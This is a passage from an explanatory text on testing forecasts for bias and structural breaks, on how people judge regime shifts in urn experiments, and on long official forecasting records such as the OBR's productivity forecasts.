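A CUSUM tuned as above works only if the errors averaged zero before any change and the user knows the size of the noise. Tests from economics and inventory control estimate both from the record, but the estimates are poor when there are few errors. People also often confuse two questions that these tests address, whether a forecast is biased and whether its bias began at some date. The ten-error series averages 0.68, which could come from a model that always forecast too low by 0.68 or from one that was accurate for four periods and then too low by about 1.1.

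### Is the forecast biased?

The simplest test computes *t*, the average error divided by its standard error, which measures how much an average of that many errors varies by chance. The ten errors have a standard deviation of 0.86, so the standard error is 0.86/√10, or 0.27, and *t* is about 2.5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, an unbiased model produces a *t* at least that far from zero about 3.4% of the time, so the result is significant at the usual 5% level.

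Ten forecast errors are usually enough to detect a large bias but not a moderate one. With ten errors, a constant bias of one standard deviation gives a significant result about 80% of the time, and a bias of half a standard deviation only about 29% of the time. Detecting the smaller bias 80% of the time takes 34 errors.

Economists more often use a regression that Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed in 1969. They fit the line *outcome = a + b × forecast* and test jointly whether a is 0 and b is 1. Holden and Peel (1990), in *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts*, showed that this condition is sufficient for unbiasedness but not necessary. The average error equals a + (b − 1) × the average forecast, which can be zero for other values of a and b. Suppose a model's forecasts range from 30 to 50 and average 40, while outcomes follow 20 + 0.5 × forecast. A forecast of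 30 is then 5 too low and a forecast of 50 is 5 too high. The joint test will correctly reject this model because its forecasts vary too much, even though their average error is zero. A test for directional error should therefore examine the average error directly. The regression also can't be used for a model that predicts 40 every month, because the slope can't be estimated if the forecast never varies.

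Inventory managers, who may have thousands of forecasts to watch, often use the *tracking signal* that D. W. Trigg proposed in 1964. It is a smoothed average of the forecast errors divided by a smoothed average of their absolute values. Each period, both averages move a fraction α of the way towards the latest value. The signal lies between −1 and +1, and it approaches +1 when nearly every recent forecast was too low.

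With α at 0.1, and starting values of 0 for the average error and 0.8 for the average size, the ten-error series ends with a signal of 0.58. For an unbiased forecast with independent errors, the signal's standard deviation is about 0.29, so 0.58 is about two standard deviations from zero. A larger α makes the signal respond faster but depend on only a few errors. With α at 0.4, two standard deviations would be about 1.25, which is more than the signal can reach.

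### Biased by a poor estimate

Bias can also come from the data used to fit the model. If a model's average was estimated from 50 observations that happened to be low, every later forecast will be too low by the same amount, even though the process never changed. An ordinary t-test does not account for this shared error.

In *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, Giacomini and Rossi (2005) simulated outcomes that were pure noise, fitted a model to 50 observations, and tested whether its later errors averaged zero. The test should have rejected that hypothesis 5% of the time.

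| Number of forecasts | Fitted once, ordinary test | Fitted once, corrected test | Refitted each period on all data so far, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.2% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 26.6% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| 150 | 32.1% | 5.2% | 4.8% |

The correction for a model fitted once multiplies the variance of the average error by 1 + n/m, where n is the number of forecasts and m is the number of observations used for fitting. With 150 forecasts and 50 fitting observations, the factor is 4, so t should be half as large. If the team had fitted its model to 20 observations before making the ten forecasts, the factor would be 1.5 and t would fall from 2.5 to 2.04, below the 5% cut-off of 2.26.

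The uncorrected test gets worse as the record of forecasts grows, because a longer record measures the model's estimation error more precisely. The bias it detects is real, but the remedy is to re-estimate the model with more data. Discarding the older data, as one might after a regime change, would make the next estimate worse.

### Errors that resemble one another

The t-test also assumes independent errors. The economist Roy Webb lists the same assumption for the standard regression test of bias. In practice, errors are often autocorrelated, meaning that each tends to resemble the one before it, so each adds less information than an independent error would.

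Suppose errors one period apart have a correlation of ρ, errors two periods apart ρ², and so on. The variance of the average error is then 1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + … = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the errors were independent. Dividing the number of errors, n, by this factor gives the *effective sample size*, n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

| Autocorrelation (ρ) | Effective sample size of ten errors | t for the ten-error series |
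|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.50 |
| 0.2 | 6.7 | 2.04 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.45 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.05 |

With an autocorrelation of 0.5, the evidence for bias is therefore weak. (The formula is an approximation for long records. The exact sum for ten errors gives an effective sample size of 3.8 and a t of 1.55, which leads to the same conclusion.)

Ten errors are too few to show which row of the table applies. The estimated autocorrelation of the series is 0.16, but an estimate from ten observations has a standard error of about 0.3, so the true value could well be 0.5. A longer record of the same model's errors, or errors from similar models, would give a better estimate.

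That record should come from before the suspected change, because a level shift itself creates autocorrelation. If independent errors shift upwards by two standard deviations halfway through a record, most errors will be close to their neighbours relative to the overall spread, and the estimated autocorrelation will be about 0.5. Correcting for this autocorrelation removes the evidence of the shift. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, also recommend estimating the correction from the period before the change.

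Autocorrelation is especially strong in the errors of forecasts made many steps ahead, because the periods they cover overlap. A forecast made in January for the following January shares eleven months with one made in February for the following February, so any surprise in those months affects both errors. If every month's surprise counts equally, errors one month apart have a correlation of 11/12, errors two months apart 10/12, and so on down to zero at twelve months. Adding up these correlations as before gives an effective sample size of about n/12. Three years of monthly errors from such forecasts therefore carry about as much information as three independent errors, and a run of 20 errors with the same sign may not be unusual.

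Statistical software can estimate these correlations and widen the standard error to match, but this works well only when the record is much longer than the forecast horizon. A cruder method is to keep only every twelfth error, which makes it obvious how little evidence there is.

### Did the bias begin at some date?

A test over a long record can miss bias when errors of opposite sign cancel out, as they did in the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts. In *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi (2021) applied the Mincer–Zarnowitz test to about four decades of these forecasts and to those from a survey of professional forecasters, whose errors followed the same pattern. Both sets passed, with p-values of about 0.8. Both failed when Rossi repeated the test in a window that moved through the record and compared the largest test statistic with a cut-off adjusted for the repeated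 testing.

The classic test for a change at a known date is the one Gregory Chow published in 1960. Applied to forecast errors, it compares how well one average fits the whole record with how well two separate averages fit the periods before and after the date. Lecture notes from MIT give the general formula. With a single average to test, it is:

F = (S − S₁ − S₂) / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2)]

S is the sum of squared deviations from the overall average, and S₁ and S₂ are the corresponding sums for the errors before and after the split. For the ten-error series, S is 6.64. Splitting the series after period 4 gives averages of −0.1 and 1.2, and S₁ + S₂ is 2.58, so F is 4.06/(2.58/8), or 12.6. The 5% cut-off is 5.3, and the probability of an F at least as large as 12.6 would be 0.8% if nothing had changed.

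This result is weaker than it looks. The F-test estimates the noise from the scatter around the two averages, which happens to have a standard deviation of only 0.57. The correct value is 1, because the series is in units of the true noise. Using that value gives a statistic of 4.06, which is barely significant against a cut-off of 3.84. Ten errors are generally too few for this test. If the average shifts by one standard deviation after the fourth error, the test detects the shift only about 28% of the time, even when the analyst knows the date.

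An analyst who picks the date by looking at the errors also needs a higher cut-off, because the largest of several F values tends to be high even when nothing has changed. The split after period 4 gives the largest F of any possible split. Seven splits leave at least two errors on each side, so multiplying 0.8% by seven gives an upper limit of about 5% on the probability that at least one would look this strong by chance. If the noise is known to be 1, the limit is about 31%.

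In 1993, Donald Andrews worked out proper cut-offs for a search over possible break dates. His test calculates the statistic for every candidate date and uses the largest. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, gives a 1% cut-off of 12.16 for a test of one parameter, compared with 6.63 when the date is known in advance. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, corrected the published cut-offs for tests of eight parameters. Under the original figures, a test at the 5% level rejected stable models 8.4% of the time.

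These cut-offs also assume a long record, and even five decades of quarterly data can be too short. Hansen tested a seven-parameter model of US economic growth on quarterly data from 1960 to 2011, about 200 observations. The largest statistic was 27, with a p-value of 0.008. He then simulated many records in which nothing changed, with the same predictors and a similar amount of noise, and calculated the largest statistic for each. About 10.6% of these statistics were at least as large as the real one, so the apparent break was no longer significant.

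Estimating the date of a break is harder still. The most likely date for a break in Hansen's growth model was the end of 1980. One standard method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, and another gave 1981 to 2011, when the data ended.

### Tests that follow the record forwards

In 1975, R. L. Brown, James Durbin and J. M. Evans proposed a test that refits the model each period on all the data so far and forecasts the next observation. It adds up the forecast errors, each adjusted for the uncertainty in the fitted model. Unlike Page's CUSUM, the sum has no allowance and never restarts. The test signals instability if the sum crosses either of two lines that move further apart over time.

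On the ten-error series, treated as data with an unknown average, the sum ends at 6.0, well inside the line at 8.5. This is partly because refitting raises the estimated average after the errors turn positive, so the later errors count for less.

*Uncovering Regimes in Out of Sample Forecast Errors from Predictive Regressions*, by da Silva Neto, Gonzalo and Pitarakis, presents a related test of whether a model performs differently in, say, recessions. The test adds up each error's deviation from the average error, taking the errors in order of some measure of the economy's condition instead of by date. The same calculation on the ten errors in date order gives 1.21, just under the 10% cut-off of 1.22.

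All these tests are meant to be used once, on a finished record. As with runs, checking every period raises the risk of a false alarm. For a 5% test of the average with known noise, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten checks and 37% after 100, and approaches certainty as the checks continue. C.-S. J. Chu, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White addressed this in 1996 with a test designed for monitoring. It starts from a historical period that the user believes to be stable, then compares the cumulative errors with limits that widen quickly enough to hold the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm to, for example, 5%.

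That is a much stricter guarantee than an average run length, since a CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. But the limits keep widening, so the later a change comes, the longer it takes to detect. Page's CUSUM seems the better choice for a team that expects to use a model for years and can tolerate an occasional false alarm.

### Testing for a forecast breakdown

A model's forecasts can get worse without any change in its average error or its parameters. Rossi points out that parameter breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for forecasts to get worse. Suppose a model of security incidents leaves out the volume of phishing emails. If that volume starts to vary more from month to month, the forecasts will become less accurate even though each email causes as many incidents as before.

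Giacomini and Rossi therefore test the model's performance directly. They say that a *forecast breakdown* has occurred when a model forecasts significantly worse than it fitted the data used to estimate it. For squared errors, the test has five steps:

1. Fit the model to the first m observations and calculate its average squared error on them.
2. Forecast the next observation and square the error.
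3. Subtract the average squared error from step 1. The difference is the *surprise loss*.
4. Repeat for each of the n forecasts, either keeping the original model or refitting it as data arrive, and average the surprise losses.
5. Divide that average by its standard error, allowing for autocorrelation and for the fitting method. A result above 1.645 indicates a breakdown at the 5% level.

The Chow test fits a second model to the later data, whereas the breakdown test evaluates the original fitting procedure by its forecasts. The difference matters when a predictor's behaviour changes but its relationship to the outcome does not. Giacomini and Rossi simulated such a case, using actual US unemployment as the predictor and keeping the relationship constant. A standard test of parameter stability wrongly found a break in 100% of the simulations. With at least 100 observations for fitting, the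 breakdown test wrongly found one in 3% to 12%.

The breakdown test can also detect repeated changes that cancel out. In another simulation, the average switched between a high and a low value every 50 periods for 600 periods, while the forecaster refitted the model to the latest 50 observations. The forecasts were too low after each upward switch and too high after each downward one. These errors largely cancel over the whole record, which makes them hard to detect with a test for one lasting change. The breakdown test used squared errors, which cannot cancel, and it detected this pattern more often than the alternatives did.

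Squaring the errors discards their sign, which makes a directional error harder to detect. Suppose a long-established model starts to forecast too low by half a standard deviation. After ten forecasts, the average error will typically be about 1.6 standard errors from zero, but the average surprise loss will be only about half a standard error from zero. In Giacomini and Rossi's simulations of a single lasting shift in the average, the breakdown test likewise had less power than both the bias test and the test of parameter stability.

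The test also gives too many false alarms when the model was fitted to few observations. Fitting adjusts the parameters to make past errors small, so future errors will be larger even if nothing changes. With k parameters and m observations, the expected gap between future and past average squared error is 2k/m times the noise variance. For five parameters and 50 observations, that is 20% of the noise variance. Giacomini and Rossi propose subtracting an estimate of this gap. The next table gives their false-alarm rates for a simple two-parameter model, against a target of 5%, with the corrected rates in parentheses.

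| Fitting observations / forecasts | Fitted once | Refitted on the latest m observations | Refitted on all data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 11.3% (6.4%) | 14.4% (5.3%) | 9.7% (5.3%) |
| 50 / 150 | 16.8% (9.5%) | 49.2% (6.8%) | 12.8% (6.5%) |
| 150 / 150 | 6.9% (5.8%) | 8.7% (5.3%) | 6.5% (5.3%) |

A model may not need replacing even when the alarm is correct. If the noise has grown but the average outcome is the same, the old forecast is usually still the best single forecast, and only the stated uncertainty should change.

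The result can also depend on which version of the data the analyst uses. Giacomini and Rossi tested the Phillips curve, a model that predicts US inflation from unemployment. Using the figures available when the forecasts would have been made, they found strong evidence of a breakdown in 12-month forecasts, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Using revised figures and a longer record, they found p-values from 0.11 to 0.95.

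### When the change is recent

Standard break tests are weakest at detecting changes in the last few periods, the ones that matter most to a forecaster deciding what to do now. A candidate date near either end of the record leaves too few observations on one side to estimate a separate average. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* notes that most research has assumed a break somewhere in the middle. Hansen's recommended rule excludes the first and last 15% of the record. With 60 months of errors, the latest date tested leaves nine months after it, so the test would exclude a change that began with the security team's seven-month run. That date would qualify only if the record were no longer than 46 months.

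A test that splits the record before a recent change may still detect it, but the unchanged months between the split and the change dilute its effect. McCracken (2012), in *Consistent Testing for Structural Change at the Ends of the Sample*, studied a Chow test that splits the record at a fixed fraction, such as halfway. The test is sure to detect the change as the record grows only if the number of observations after the change grows faster than the square root of the record's length, so adding old data doesn't make up for having few new observations.

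One very large error can make a test of the average less significant. Iacone and colleagues proved that as a single observation grows, t approaches 1 in absolute value, however long the record is, because the observation raises the average and the standard error by the same proportion. If the last of the ten errors were 20 instead of 1.1, t would fall from 2.5 to 1.3. They saw this effect when they compared professional forecasts of US economic growth with a naive forecast of no growth. The professional forecasts were significantly better only when the comparison excluded the COVID-19 period.

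In 2003, Andrews published a test for a change at the end of a record. To detect a shift in the average error, it compares the average of the last m errors with the average of every earlier block of m consecutive errors. The p-value is the share of earlier blocks whose averages are at least as extreme. The test doesn't assume that the errors are normal or independent, because the earlier blocks contain the process's usual autocorrelation. If the security team has 60 months of errors from before its seven-month run, it has 54 earlier blocks, and the run is significant at the 5% level if no more than two of them are at least as extreme.

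The test has its own limits. The 54 blocks overlap heavily, so they contain only about eight separate seven-month periods. Iacone and colleagues add that the noise must have been equally large throughout the earlier record, a condition many economic series would not meet. McCracken notes that even a very long record does not guarantee detection, though simulations have found reasonable power. The test also needs a long record from before the change. The ten-error series has only four errors before the suspected change, too few to form even one six-error block to compare with the last six.

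## How well people judge whether a regime has changed

Many forecasters never run a formal test. They look at the last few errors and decide by eye whether the model still works. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement since the 1960s. In some early experiments people noticed changes too late, and in others they saw changes that had not happened. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, offered one explanation for both mistakes and tested it in three experiments.

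They give a business example of each mistake. In the late 1970s the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its dominance of the American market as a result. In the late 1980s Xerox moved resources into an X-ray method of making computer chips, expecting an industry-wide shift that never came. Such examples are easy to pick in hindsight, and nobody can say how sure either company should have been at the time. Laboratory studies avoid this second problem because the experimenter can calculate how sure a participant should be.

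### Balls from an urn that may change

In these experiments, a computer draws balls from a red urn, which holds mostly red balls. Before each draw, it may switch permanently to a blue urn with the opposite mix. A blue ball, like a forecast error in the suspicious direction, is more likely after a change but can also occur without one.

The experimenters tell subjects the mix and the probability of a switch, so the Bayesian calculation described earlier gives an exact answer after every ball. A blue ball multiplies the odds of a switch by 1.5 if the urns are split 60/40, by 3 if they are split 75/25 and by 9 if they are split 90/10. If the first two balls are blue, the probability of a switch is 17% with 60/40 urns and a 5% chance of switching before each draw, but 96% with 90/10 urns and a 20% chance.

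In the first study, 40 people recruited at the University of Chicago each saw 18 sequences of ten balls. Massey and Wu combined the three mixes above with switch probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% to make 12 conditions, and kept the mix and the switch probability on the screen. After each ball, subjects stated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more money for more accurate answers. Their answers differed from the Bayesian probabilities by an average of 17 percentage points, with a median of 8. Subjects earned $11.62 on average, while someone who calculated perfectly would have earned $14.23.

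Massey and Wu focused on how far each blue ball moved a subject's answer. They compared each revision with the one Bayes' rule required from that subject's previous answer, so an early mistake did not count against later revisions. The median revision was 8.4 points instead of 15.8. With 90/10 urns and a 20% switch probability, it was 11.6 points instead of 23.1, and with 60/40 urns and a 2% probability, it was 2.2 instead of 5.6. Subjects underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions, and they did so most when a ball's color was a reliable sign of its urn and switches were common.

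### System neglect

Massey and Wu call their explanation *system neglect*. People respond mainly to the signals they see and too little to the system that produced them, meaning how noisy the signals are and how often change happens. The idea extends work by the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky on coins known to land either 70% heads or 70% tails. People found 4 heads in 5 tosses more convincing than 32 heads in 60, although the second result is stronger evidence. They focused on the proportion of heads and gave too little weight to the number of tosses.

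Someone who reacts to a blue ball in much the same way in every condition will tend to overreact when signals are noisy and change is rare, and to underreact when signals are precise and change is common. This prediction is only about how reactions differ between conditions, so a person who underreacts in all of them still shows system neglect if the underreaction is worst when signals are precise and change is common.

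The raw revisions from the first study are weaker support for this than they look. Subjects' revisions were about five times as large in the most extreme precise condition as in the most extreme noisy one, and the correct ratio was about four, so by that measure subjects distinguished the two conditions well enough. Better evidence comes from a model Massey and Wu fitted to all the answers to estimate the values subjects acted on. Subjects treated balls that should have multiplied the odds by 1.5, 3 and 9 as if they multiplied them by about 2.1, 2.8 and 5.6. They treated switch probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% as if they were about 3.4%, 5.8%, 7.1% and 10%, so a tenfold range shrank to a threefold one.

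Random error could produce a similar pattern. If the correct answer is close to 100%, nearly all mistakes will be too low, and if it is close to zero, nearly all will be too high. The second study avoided this problem by using sequences whose correct final answer was always near 40%, 50% or 60%. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones give 41% with 60/40 urns and a 5% switch probability. The sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red also gives 41% with 80/20 urns and a 15% switch probability. If subjects made only random mistakes, they should have been about equally wrong in both cases.

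Thirty-two undergraduates each judged 30 sequences of six balls. Their estimates of the probability that the regime had changed were too high mostly in the noisy, stable conditions and too low mostly in the precise, unstable ones. Of 27 comparisons between conditions, 23 went the way system neglect predicts, as did most of the comparisons for 29 of the 32 students. The fitted model implies that a blue ball led subjects to multiply the odds of a change by about 2.6 with both 70/30 and 80/20 urns, when the correct figures were 2.3 and 4 respectively. Subjects earned $7.70 on average, while perfect calculation would have earned $10.16.

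In the third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball, at 9 cents for each correct prediction. The conditions were the same as in the first study, except that the lowest switch probability was 2.5%. The students were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for the Bayesian predictions. They also changed their predictions too often, on 16.1% of occasions instead of 11.3%.

A subject should start predicting blue once the probability of a switch passes 50%. With 90/10 urns and a 20% switch probability, subjects waited until it averaged 90%. One blue ball is enough to pass 50% there, so many of them must have waited for a second. With 60/40 urns and a 2.5% switch probability, they first predicted blue when the probability averaged only 11%. Two blue balls at the start of a sequence would give that probability, but it takes seven in a row to pass 50%. Stray guesses probably exaggerate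 this result, because any early guess of blue in that condition comes at a low probability. In the fitted model, subjects were again almost insensitive to the mix of balls, acting as if a blue ball multiplied the odds of a switch by 3.3, 2.7 and 3.0 in the three types of urn.

Subjects were more likely to underreact than overreact when they stated probabilities, and more likely to overreact when they predicted colours. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state probabilities start from their last answer and adjust it too little, whereas a prediction can only stay the same or flip. If they are right, an analyst who has to either keep a model or replace it, much like the subjects in the third study, may be more prone to overreact than one who reports a probability each month.

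### Does practice help?

Subjects in those studies faced a new combination of urns and switch probability in almost every sequence, so they had little chance to learn how any one system behaved. Li, Massey and Wu (2025), in *Learning to detect change*, therefore gave each of 240 participants a single system for 20 sequences of ten balls. After each sequence, participants learned whether and when the switch had occurred.

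Practice helped only a little. System neglect was strongest in the first four sequences, but 40 of 48 comparisons between conditions still went in the predicted direction in the last four. *Learning to Detect Change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013), a draft of the study, reports that average earnings, scaled to a full session, rose from $10.73 in the first fifth of the experiment to $11.33 in the last, and concludes that performance improved. The published version uses a fairer measure, because some sequences are easier than others. It compares earnings with what a perfect calculator would have made on the same sequences, and finds no significant improvement overall. Clear improvement occurred mostly with the 90/10 urns.

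Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how consistent the feedback was. They approximated each participant's behaviour with a simple rule that adds a fixed amount to the probability after a blue ball and another fixed amount, usually negative, after a red one. They then found the version of the rule that would have earned the most on each sequence and tested it on the others. In one condition with 90/10 urns, the best rule for one sequence earned between $0.48 and $0.80 on the others. In a condition with 75/25 urns, the results for one sequence's best rule ranged from a loss of $0.64 to a gain of $0.77. A participant who adopted the rule that worked best on that sequence would often have done worse on the next.

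Forecasters usually get poorer feedback than the participants, who learned the truth 20 times, within minutes each time. A forecaster may wait years to find out whether a run of errors marked a real change, and may see only a few such runs in a career.

### Brain imaging and a rival explanation

Wang, Wu and Wu (2026), in *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner, using switch probabilities of 1%, 5% and 10%. Subjects treated these as about 3.7%, 5.2% and 6.5% on average. They treated balls that should have multiplied the odds by 1.5, 3 and 9 as if they multiplied them by 2.0, 2.3 and 3.5. Subjects who badly neglected the switch probability did not necessarily neglect the strength of the evidence, or vice versa.

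The brain scans are consistent with this. Activity in a network of frontal and parietal regions tracked the strength of the evidence from each ball. After blue balls, subjects whose activity there varied more with the mix of colours in the urns also tended to use the mix more in their answers (correlations of 0.32 to 0.58, significant in four of the five regions). Sensitivity to the switch probability was instead correlated with activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead (correlations of −0.37 and −0.38). Those two results are only just significant (p-values of 0.047 and 0.043) and come from 29 people, so they need replication. Two control experiments, one in which no switch was possible and one in which people only typed numbers, make it less likely that the activity linked to subjects' stated probabilities came from judging colours or pressing buttons.

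In comments published with Wang and colleagues' paper, one of the journal's reviewers accepted that people distinguish too little between the conditions, but doubted that this shows neglect. The reviewer suggested that people may shift each stated number towards the average of the conditions they have met. The switch probabilities in the experiment average about 5%, and subjects overestimated the 1% probability, underestimated the 10% one and were nearly right about the 5% one. The reviewer added that some subjects may have ignored the numbers altogether, or shifted their answers towards 50%.

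Massey and Wu's second study, cited in the reply, matched the correct answers across conditions. This is a good response to the idea that people shade their answers, but it doesn't rule out averaging. Subjects in that study also met every condition, and if they had pulled the mix and the switch probability towards the average of each, they would have made the same pattern of mistakes.

The learning experiment is a better test because each participant saw only one system and had no other conditions to average over. The pattern still appeared, with 43 of 48 comparisons in the predicted direction, but it was somewhat weaker than in the original study. Averaging may therefore explain part of the effect, though participants could also have brought expectations from outside the laboratory. The reviewer proposed comparing experiments with different average switch probabilities. In Massey and Wu's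 first study, the average was about 9%, and subjects treated 5% as 5.8% and 10% as 7.1%. Both estimates are slightly higher than in the scanner study, as expected if subjects were averaging, but the difference is small and the two studies differed in other ways. The journal's editors concluded that the scanner experiment alone cannot settle the question.

### Reading a short run of errors

The table applies the scanner study's average estimates to a simple case, in which the first three balls are all blue.

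| Urns and switch probability | Correct probability of a switch | Probability implied by subjects' average estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40, 1% | 7% | 35% |
| 75/25, 5% | 69% | 55% |
| 90/10, 10% | 99% | 82% |

An analyst can place a real series on this scale by comparing the size of the suspected shift with the noise. For a shift of 0.4 standard deviations of the noise, one forecast error provides about as much evidence, on average, as one ball from the 60/40 urns. The 75/25 urns correspond to a shift of about 1 standard deviation, and the 90/10 urns to about 1.9.

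The security team's original seven errors belong near the top of the table. Suppose the team is looking for a lasting rise of 2.4 incidents a month, or 0.4 standard deviations, and such rises begin about once in 100 months. Before seeing the errors, the team should put the chance of a change within seven months at 7%. The errors raise that to only about 10%. Seven misses in the same direction look like much stronger evidence, and people in the experiments tended to overreact in this kind of setting. For a series with large shifts every ten periods or so, the danger is waiting too long. With 90/10 urns and a 10% switch probability, two blue balls at the start make a switch 92% likely, so waiting for a third or fourth delays the forecaster's response.

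These calculations need a noise level and a rate of change. The experimenters supplied both, but real forecasters have to estimate them, which limits what the experiments can show about forecasters. A subject who treats a stated rate of 1% as 3.7% has made a mistake, but an analyst who has estimated 1% from a short record might be right to move it towards the rate in similar series, because the estimate is uncertain. Subjects also knew that there were only two possible urns and at most one switch, whereas a forecaster may not know what a change would look like.

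The experiments also left out most reasons for wanting a particular answer. Massey and Wu point out that changing strategy is expensive, and that someone with a stake in the old regime, such as a retailer with many shops, may be slower to accept a new one. An analyst who built the model has a similar stake. These pressures favour underreaction, so they could work against a forecaster's tendency to overreact to a noisy series.

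Massey and Wu advise decision makers to put more effort into studying their environment, especially how stable it is and how informative its signals are. For an analyst, this means writing down the noise level and the rate of change before looking at the latest errors. Li and colleagues suggest better record-keeping, a waiting period before reacting, and rules that limit discretion. A waiting period suits noisy series that rarely change, but it would make matters worse where signals are precise and change is common. The right response to one more error varies too much for a single habit to work everywhere. In their simple rule, the best increase after a blue ball was 5 percentage points with 60/40 urns and a 2% switch probability, but 58 points with 90/10 urns and a 20% switch probability.

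## What long forecasting records show

Official forecasters also face a difficulty that the urn experiments left out: statisticians may revise the outcomes years later.

### Productivity in the United Kingdom

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the UK government's official economic forecasts since 2010. Its tax revenue forecasts depend heavily on how fast it expects productivity, or output per hour of work, to grow. Productivity grew by about 2.2% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and, on the figures in use until 2026, by about 0.5% a year in the decade after it. The OBR kept forecasting a recovery, so its errors were repeatedly negative, with productivity growing more slowly than forecast. The OBR's *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025) acknowledges that successive forecasts were too optimistic and that, over ten years, the OBR lowered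 its medium-term growth assumption from about 2.2% to 1.25%.

*Trend setters* (Christensen and Thwaites, 2025) traces the main revisions up to March 2025. *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* (Moore) reports the figures for the November 2025 cut.

| Date | Assumed growth at the end of the forecast | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Cut by 0.6 percentage points | More weight on growth since the crisis |
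| March 2020 | Cut by 0.1 points | Continued weak growth, and Brexit |
| March 2025 | Kept at about 1.25% | Roughly halfway between the decades before and after the crisis |
| November 2025 | Cut to 1.0% | A review of the UK's record and other countries' |

The 2017 cut did not stop the errors, based on the data available at the time. Christensen and Thwaites put growth at only 0.1% a year between early 2021 and early 2025. The OBR had earlier resisted another cut because of "data volatility" and "temporary factors", according to City AM's *Productivity growth twitchy in wake-up call for OBR and Reeves*.

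A year after the 2025 cut, a new way of measuring hours worked substantially changed the productivity record. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) had been asking people how long they worked. Taylor (2026), in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, explains that this increasingly overstated average hours and so understated the growth of output per hour. The new method, which combines several sources, raised estimated growth between 2009 and 2019 from 0.7% a year to 1.3%. The shortfall against the pre-crisis rate of 2.2% fell from 1.5 percentage points to 0.9, so about two-fifths of the apparent slowdown was a measurement error.

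The slowdown was real but harder to detect than it seemed. Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation of about 1 point around its average. A CUSUM that allows one false alarm every 50 years would detect a fall of 1.5 points in about three years and a fall of 0.9 points in five or six.

The new figures also suggest that the OBR made its latest cut to assumed productivity growth at a bad time. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026), in *Q3 2026*, report that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 8.8% above its 2019 level. That is about 1.2% a year, close to the 1.25% that the OBR had just abandoned. Productivity grew by 2.5% over the latest year, while the OBR had forecast trend growth of 0.7% for 2026. The Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* (2026) judged that the lowered assumption now looks below the post-crisis average.

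The error may therefore have reversed, though one good year is not enough to show that. Annual growth on the new measure fell from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.6% in the fourth, and the OBR was forecasting an underlying trend on the old measure.

The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2017), published a month before the largest cut, contained a clue to the measurement problem. Productivity had "once again" been weaker than forecast, while employment and average hours had been higher. A survey that overstates hours could produce this pattern, because it makes hours look higher and productivity lower without changing the figure for total output. But the pattern could also be real, if people worked longer and produced less per hour. Telling the two apart requires comparing the survey with an independent count. *UK national productivity trends* (Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen, 2026)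 made this comparison for output per worker from late 2024 to mid-2026, and found growth of 2.8% using payroll records but 0.3% using the old survey.

The decision was difficult even though the data were known to be faulty. Christensen and Thwaites estimated from tax records that productivity had grown by 1.6% in the year to mid-2025, while the official figures showed a fall of 0.5%. They still recommended a lower forecast because they believed that the survey's latest employment level was about right, so faster recent productivity growth implied slower growth earlier. The revision a year later changed the figures for average hours as far back as the financial crisis.

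### Inflation and solar power

Central banks' inflation errors were larger but ended sooner. In December 2020, US Federal Reserve policymakers' median projection for inflation during 2021 was 1.8%. A year later, their median projection for 2022 was 2.6%. Inflation was between 5.5% and 6% in both years. The Federal Reserve at first attributed the rise to pandemic disruptions that it expected to fade, and stopped calling it "transitory" at the end of November 2021. By December 2022, policymakers projected 3.1% for 2023, which was slightly too high.

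The OBR made a similar mistake about the rise in energy prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. According to its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), the OBR was about right on the direct effect on inflation but underestimated the second-round effects, which included unusually large wage rises in a tight labour market. Its March 2023 and March 2024 forecasts both underestimated growth in the cash value of the economy. Both errors came from the same shock, so they are weaker evidence than two independent errors would be. The OBR has since changed some of its short-term inflation equations and its assumption about how energy prices feed through to other prices. A new rise in energy prices in 2026 will test those changes.

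Through the 2010s, the main scenarios in the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* showed annual solar installations growing slowly or levelling off, while actual installations multiplied. The agency repeatedly raised its figures, but installations kept exceeding them. It has long replied that the scenarios show the results of existing and announced policies and are not forecasts. That is a fair point about any one edition, since governments later adopted stronger policies, but a reader who used the scenarios as forecasts still needed to correct for the repeated underestimates. Raising the starting point to the latest year's installations was not enough, because the projected growth from that point was also too slow.

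### Why a shift in the average does so much damage

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry have argued since the 1990s that forecast errors come mainly from changes in the process being forecast. *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2010) cites this argument and Hendry's more specific claim that forecasts fail mainly because of shifts in a model's fixed components, such as its average or trend. Economists often call a level shift a *location shift*.

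A small example shows why location shifts matter more than other changes. Suppose the security team's model forecasts that incidents will move halfway back to an average of 40 each month, so after a month with 50 incidents it forecasts 45. If the true average rises to 50, monthly counts will typically be about 50 and the forecasts about 5 too low, month after month, because the model treats every high count as a temporary departure from 40.

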